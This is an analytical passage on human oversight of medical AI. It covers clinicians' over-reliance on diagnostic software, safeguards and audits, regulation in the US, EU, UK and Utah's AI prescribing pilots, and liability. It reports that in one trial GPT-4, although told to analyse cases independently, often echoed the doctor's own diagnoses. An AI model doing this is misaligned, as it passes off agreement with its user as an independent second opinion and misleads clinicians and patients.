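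*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some of the doctors may have seen the right answer and rejected it, and others may not have known how to prompt the model to get it.

Past experience can cause this kind of distrust. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* recorded whether radiologists had used older detection software, because a senior colleague told the researchers that many had had bad experiences with it.

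A safeguard against over-reliance can easily make reviewers reject correct output more often. Suppose an on-screen warning makes the less experienced reader in the earlier example reject an extra 10% of all positives. She removes about 8 more false alarms but also turns away about 9 more people with the disease. If a trial measured only how often reviewers accepted wrong output, the warning would appear to have worked.

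### Recording one's own judgement first

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the software's are less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion without noticing that they disagree with it. In a mild version of this approach, radiologists in the MASAI trial looked at each mammogram before switching on the software's marks.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, first released as a preprint in 2025, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two possible orders of consulting AI. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. The AI-first group saw the software's diagnoses before giving their own. The AI-second group wrote down their answers first, using ordinary reference sources if they wished, then saw the software's analysis and could revise their answers.

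| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the software (AI-second group) | 75% |
| AI-second, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first, final answers | 85% |

The software alone scored close to 90%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

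The trial was a poor test of having doctors record their own judgement first. The software was more accurate than the doctors, so those who followed it more closely would score higher. An independent first answer is most useful when the software is wrong, but the researchers did not plant errors or count how often doctors adopted wrong suggestions. The trial does show that this safeguard can reduce accuracy somewhat when the software is good.

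Writing down an answer first also didn't always stop doctors from replacing it with a worse one. After the AI-second group saw the software's analysis, its score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). In 11 of those 12 cases, the score fell by one point out of four.

In the AI-second group, the software received the doctor's diagnoses together with the case, and it often repeated them. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently first, but in 48% of a sample of these cases, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When it had not seen a doctor's answers, the same complete overlap occurred in only 3% of cases. A doctor who treats such agreement as a second opinion is therefore relying partly on her own opinion.

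A simple technical remedy is to have the software finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, and display the result only after the doctor has answered. Instructing the software to ignore the doctor's answer was not enough.

The procedure also depends on people following it. Six of the 43 doctors in the AI-second group did not always do so, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. Doctors who did follow the instructions took about a minute and a half longer per case than the AI-first group. That is manageable when a written case takes an average of 12 minutes, but a radiologist reading hundreds of mammograms would notice even a few extra seconds on each.

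### Critiques, uncertainty and explanations

Software can critique the clinician's answer instead of only giving its own. In theory, a critique gives her a specific point to check or dispute. If the critique is that her diagnosis doesn't explain a patient's rash, she can re-examine the rash. A diagnosis alone leaves her little to do but accept or reject it.

In Everett and colleagues' system, the doctor and the software each gave their diagnoses, and the software then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The researchers credit this design for the improvement in scores, because an earlier study with the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4 had found no significant benefit. But about a third of the doctors in the earlier study had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so the earlier group may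 have been worse at using it. Both groups in the later trial could also see the table, so its effect can't be separated from that of the software's own diagnoses.

In the AI-second group, the software failed to display the comparison in 10% of cases. It also made mistakes, such as labeling a patient's temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) a fever. One doctor noticed and corrected this error, but clinicians can do so only when the software cites a fact they can check.

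Displaying the software's uncertainty is meant to show reviewers what to check most carefully. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, and Cusacovich and colleagues also recommend clearer displays of uncertainty. Neither team tested this in its experiment. The display is only as reliable as the probabilities it shows. If the software labelled a mistake "99% certain", a reviewer would probably be more likely to accept it than if she had seen no number.

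Cusacovich and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, conclude that explanations of the software's answers do not reliably prevent over-reliance on their own. Explanations are meant to expose bad reasoning, such as an answer based on a scratch on the film. One likely reason they fall short is that readers need expertise to tell a bad explanation from a good one. A box around a normal blood vessel might look absurd to an ophthalmologist but convincing to a nurse. If so, explanations would work worst for non-specialists, who most need the safeguard.

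Clinicians' impressions can't replace testing for any of these designs. Nearly all the doctors in Everett's trial said the software's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, and the Spanish doctors rated their satisfaction with their assistant 4.5 out of 5, but neither result shows whether the software was right.

### Training and planted test cases

Training should help clinicians recognise the kinds of mistakes a tool makes. A radiologist who knows that her software often flags calcified arteries can check for them. General training about AI seems less effective. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Cusacovich and colleagues say other recent trials suggest that such training helps doctors get more out of language models. Both findings could be true, because doctors may learn to use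 good output without learning to recognise bad output.

General advice to think more slowly has a similar weakness. Sánchez notes that attempts to train people out of their biases have had inconsistent results, and that gaps in knowledge cause diagnostic errors about as often as biases do. Thinking more slowly won't help a nurse recognize macular swelling if they have never learned what it looks like.

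Planted test cases give reviewers practice at catching software errors. The clinic takes stored images with a known diagnosis, attaches a wrong software result to some of them and mixes them into the reviewer's ordinary work. Immediately after reviewing one, she learns that it was a test and whether she caught the error, so nobody acts on the case. Knowing that any result could be a test might also keep her alert.

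The clinic can use the same cases to measure over-reliance if it also has reviewers read some of the difficult images with the software's result hidden. Detecting a 17-point effect takes roughly 260 readings, which ten reviewers can complete in six months by each doing one a week. The clinic should plant correct results too, or it will reward reviewers for rejecting everything.

The experiments with planted errors described so far have measured how much people miss, but haven't shown how to reduce it. In the one on teaching videos, experts often left their own rating unchanged even when they had noticed the AI's mistake. Asking reviewers only whether the software was wrong would therefore overstate how well they protect patients, so a test should record the decision they would have made.

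### Auditing overrides and limiting workload

Software can log every case in which the reviewer overrules it. The log takes little effort to keep and covers real patients, but the override rate is hard to interpret by itself. A low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

Over-reliance is easier to detect with an advance estimate of how often an independent reviewer would overrule the software. In the earlier example, an ophthalmologist who judged the 168 positives for herself would overturn about 77 of them, or 46%. If the log shows that she overturned only 10, she is probably accepting many false alarms. MASAI's radiologists often overruled the software. The ECHO Autism physicians never overruled a definite result from Canvas Dx, which could mean either that the software was good or that they relied on it too much.

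To tell these apart, an auditor needs later diagnoses or blinded second readings, including for cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, because a reviewer who over-relies on it accepts its errors instead of overriding them. If the reviewer also recorded her own judgement before seeing the software's, the auditor can see when she gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. This may be a better reason to record her judgement first than any protection against over-reliance it gives at the time.

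Limits on workload address a more basic problem, which is that a tired or hurried reviewer can save effort by agreeing with the software and will usually be right. In the Spanish simulation, the assistant seemed to help less when a doctor had done more consultations in the previous two hours, but the result was not statistically significant. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell while their centres were doing 74% more colonoscopies, and the study cannot show how much of the fall came from the extra work. A randomised trial of different daily limits could measure the effect of workload separately.

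A limit would use up some of the time the software is supposed to save. A careful review of the 168 positives took the ophthalmologist nearly six hours. If a manager allows her only two hours, she will still sign off on all 168, but she will have an average of 43 seconds for each photograph.

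## Who must sign, and pilots that withdraw the signature in stages

An ophthalmologist signs for each photograph in the same way whether she has 43 seconds to read it or two minutes. Whether anyone has to sign depends on the law. Most current rules require that a person be able to overrule the software, but few specify how carefully that person must look or whether they must be a specialist.

### American rules on who may act on the output

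In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states license the people who practise medicine. The FDA authorises a device for a particular use, which can specify the patients it is for, who may use it and what they may do with the output. A nurse can therefore refer a patient based on IDx-DR's result without an ophthalmologist confirming it, while a paediatrician has to use Canvas Dx alongside her own judgement.

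The authorised use restricts the manufacturer more than the clinician. A company may not promote its device for other purposes, but doctors can generally use it in other ways because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. A clinic that relied on IDx-DR for a 12-year-old would be outside the authorised use, and state law would largely determine whether it had done anything wrong.

Some software escapes the device rules altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support software, and the FDA updated its non-binding interpretation in January 2026. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* lists the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

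1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from another measuring instrument.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets her review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Under the first condition, the FDA still supervises software that reads mammograms, retinal photographs or heart tracings, even if a specialist checks every result. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey he expects the update to have little effect on such tools.

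It matters more for language models. A model can now turn a radiologist's written findings into a report with a specific diagnostic recommendation without counting as a device, if a professional reviews, revises and finalises it. Lotter says the FDA's 2022 guidance would have treated such a model as a device. The updated guidance also exempts software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

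An American version of AI Consult, the program that comments on clinical officers' notes in Nairobi, would probably meet the first three conditions. The fourth is harder to judge because it refers to a health care professional, not a specialist, and a nurse may be able to read the reasons for a recommendation but not tell whether they are right. The exemption therefore makes most sense for users who can check the reasons themselves, and those users have the least need for the software's advice.

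### Judging software by its competency

An authorised use is easy to write for software that detects one disease, but hard to write for a language model that can comment on any disease, because the developer cannot measure the model's sensitivity for each one. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that federal health officials are weighing how to regulate generative AI devices. It also reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and fear confusion between regulators.

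State licensing of doctors is the obvious model for judging competency. A medical board relies on a doctor's training and examinations rather than testing her on every disease she might meet, and it can discipline her later if she practises badly. For software, this could mean a broad examination followed by close monitoring.

The legal doubts seem reasonable. If the FDA found a program competent to diagnose patients, a state could still object that the program had no licence to practise. Each regulator might also assume that the other was watching for mistakes. A practical difficulty is that an examination would probably use actors or written cases, and language models have done much better with these than they have been shown to do with real patients.

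### Oversight under the European AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. AI that is a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk AI. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

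The design has to let the overseer:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the risk of over-reliance;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the hospital or clinic has to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this requires anyone to confirm each result before acting on it. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for diagnosis. A hospital could arguably comply by having a radiologist monitor ChestLink's performance and switch it off if necessary, without reading the X-rays it clears, although national law might still require a human report.

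The Act also leaves open what "competence" means for a given tool. It might mean specialist training in the disease, or only a course on the software.

### The British commission's 44 recommendations

The MHRA, Britain's device regulator, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) on September 10. The hospital doctor and general practitioner who chaired the commission write in their foreword that patients, carers and the public consistently stressed human oversight and wanted it to remain clear who is accountable.

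The law firm Mills & Reeve summarises the recommendations in *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The commission wants regulators to rely less on a single assessment before sale and more on evidence from routine use. It proposes staged authorisation, in which a product enters use under controlled conditions while its manufacturer collects more evidence. Manufacturers would have to show how a product performs in different groups of patients and keep monitoring this after approval. They might also have to specify how clinics should use the product and train their staff.

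Monitoring could show when a product became less accurate after approval. Regulators could also approve some updates in advance, as the FDA already has for Canvas Dx.

Mills & Reeve describe model cards and labels that would show users what a product is for, how well it performs and how it has changed. A clinic could have all this information and still not tell a patient that software had read her photograph. A patient's right to know would therefore require a duty on the clinic as well as on the manufacturer. In Utah's prescription pilot, the company must already tell patients that they are dealing with AI before it discusses their request.

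All 44 recommendations have since been accepted, according to Mills & Reeve, but most of the legal detail is still to come. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on updates to AI devices by December 2026, and a full timetable for implementation should follow in spring 2027. The regulator has also invited companies to apply for the third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing AI devices under supervision.

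### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than Britain and is already withdrawing physicians' review in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to a year if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. Most of its medical pilots concern treatment rather than screening, but they are a rare test of how to decide when a signature is no longer needed. One project is closer to screening and, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), tests whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist.

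The best-documented pilot is Doctronic's, which went live in January 2026. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the software renews a prescription:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the label and checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription.
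3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, fills it or refers it to a Doctronic physician.

The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

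Under the original agreement, a physician would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Physicians would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. But the pilot covered 192 drugs, according to Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, so the first 250 patients would have provided little more than one renewal per drug. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the office must still approve the move (the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*).

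After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where its software and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

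TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with the software in most cases over five months. In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah said reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that it tended to be too cautious. Agreement between reviewers is a sensible standard, but the comparison favours the software if reviewers saw its recommendation before deciding.

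### The licensing board's objections

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it had started. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and check for side effects and new interactions. Without this, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

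The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that physicians were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. It also said the software had to carry out a full assessment in every phase.

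Physicians were still reviewing every renewal, which is a good reason not to fear the first phase but is little evidence about the later ones. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the move to those later phases, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

The main disagreement is over what the software should be compared with. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a program that asks about side effects every time might be more thorough than current practice. But its checks are only as reliable as the patient's answers. The list of approved drugs includes hydroxychloroquine, a lupus treatment that can damage the retina over years of use, so patients taking it need eye examinations. A patient who wrongly believes she has had one could get a renewal that her own doctor, looking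 at her records, would have questioned.

The office took up this problem in May. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) evaluated whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared the benefits of access with the limited information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions. The state later listed better use of health records among its improvements to the pilot. It also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. The licensing board set up a working group that now meets with the office about proposed pilots.

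The state is allowing the pilots because it is short of clinicians and lacks evidence about what its rules should be. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, the office's director, also mentions long waits and high prices. These are good reasons to run an experiment, but they do not show that it has to end with physicians reviewing only a small sample.

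### Acne prescriptions from Nolla Health

Nolla Health's acne pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, lets software make the first prescribing decision. Patients fill in a medical questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The software then scores the severity of the acne and picks one of eight topical treatments. It must refer severe cases to a clinician and may not treat children or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

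HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describe the stages of review. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the stages for a third pilot, in which Legion Health's software renews psychiatric medicines.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
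|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, at least weekly |
| Later review | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians required | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

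In the first stage of Nolla's pilot, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the company must also have had no serious adverse events and have written approval from the state. The licensing board, which Nolla met with before the pilot began, chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that acne creams and gels carry little risk, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. His argument is fair for the drugs but weaker for the diagnosis. If the software mistook a skin cancer for acne, the cancer could grow untreated even if the cream did no harm. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says AI that practises medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people, and doubts that it can.

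### What 100 cases can show

Suppose that none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 3%, the chance of seeing no cases among 100 patients would be:

> 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the usual statistical standard rules out serious-harm rates above about 3%, but not lower rates. At a rate of 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm in 100 patients. Dividing three by the number of patients gives a quick estimate of this limit.

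| Patients, none seriously harmed | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of this clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A 3% harm rate would be unacceptable for an acne cream. Nobody expects a rate that high, but that confidence comes from what doctors already know about these drugs, not from the first 100 patients. Doctronic's 250 prescriptions per group could rule out rates above about 1.2%, which is not very reassuring for a group that includes blood thinners.

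The first stage is even less informative than the table suggests. If two physicians stop a dangerous prescription, the record shows no harm. A clean record at this stage is evidence about the software and two physicians together, but the next stage removes the physicians' approval. In the first stage, the state should count the dangerous prescriptions that the physicians stopped.

The 95% agreement target is a weak test as well. If the physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%. The agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally. If 4% of patients should not get a prescription, software that prescribed to everyone could still reach 96% agreement. The state partly addresses this by also requiring that the software never miss a mandatory reason to stop, such as pregnancy.

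Nolla has evidence beyond the first 100 patients. Zaid Fadul, its chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's claim that its software agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. Ten thousand cases are enough to detect fairly rare disagreements. But both figures come from the company, and the 96% measures agreement with doctors rather than patient outcomes.

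Later reviews can find rarer mistakes, but by then the patient may have started treatment. Monthly sampling also catches fewer errors than people may expect. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month contain a serious error and a physician reviews a random 100, she has about a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. Nolla says a physician will also review every case with a side effect, which should catch some of the errors the sample misses. A better plan would send more of the unusual cases to the physician and keep a smaller random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

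### Who is liable for a wrong result

Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries a licensed physician's name, even when no physician has looked at it. The state gives up only its own enforcement of certain rules. According to the office's FAQ, patients keep their right to sue, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

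The office also says that the licensing standards for the named professionals are "untouched", but Doctronic's agreement is more lenient. The licensing division promised not to act against a physician for unprofessional conduct if she was merely the named prescriber, relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A patient could still sue her, but in these cases her signature does not show that anyone checked the prescription.

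Outside the pilots, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician in her position, and that this caused the harm. Courts usually hold a general practitioner to the standard of a general practitioner, not an ophthalmologist. She would have a reasonable defence for following a wrong result if the device was authorised, she used it as instructed and she had no reason to doubt the result. The defence would be much weaker if the patient had blurred vision, the photograph was of someone else, or the device was not authorised for patients of that age.

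Overriding the software carries a different risk. The patient normally has no injury to sue over if the clinician corrects a wrong result. But if she rejects a correct warning, the log records that decision under her name, and she would need to show a good reason for it, such as a test result the software did not have. A cautious clinician may therefore find it safer to agree with the software, which defeats the purpose of her review.

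The British commission uses the term "liability sinks" for clinicians and health services that take the blame for errors caused partly by the software or by how the service was set up. The problem is most serious for non-specialists, who can be responsible for catching errors they were never trained to recognise. Mills & Reeve report that the commission called for a more structured approach to liability but left specific proposals to other work already under way.

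A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. If the product was only meant to assist, the manufacturer can argue that the clinician should have caught the mistake. It largely loses that argument when it sells an autonomous device, because the device is meant to work without anyone at the clinic interpreting the image. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance for them. Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has said that the company does so. The clinic remains responsible for its own part, such as photographing the right patient and sending the referral.

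The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product, and will apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. American courts have not consistently treated software as a product.

A manufacturer that accepts liability still does not promise that its tool will find every case. A tool with an authorised sensitivity of 87% will miss 13 of every 100 people with the disease even when it works as described. Those 13 could find it hard to prove that the tool was defective, or that the nurse who followed its instructions was negligent. A specialist who missed the same lesion might have been negligent, so replacing the specialist with software could leave a patient without a claim for compensation, even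 if the software makes fewer mistakes.
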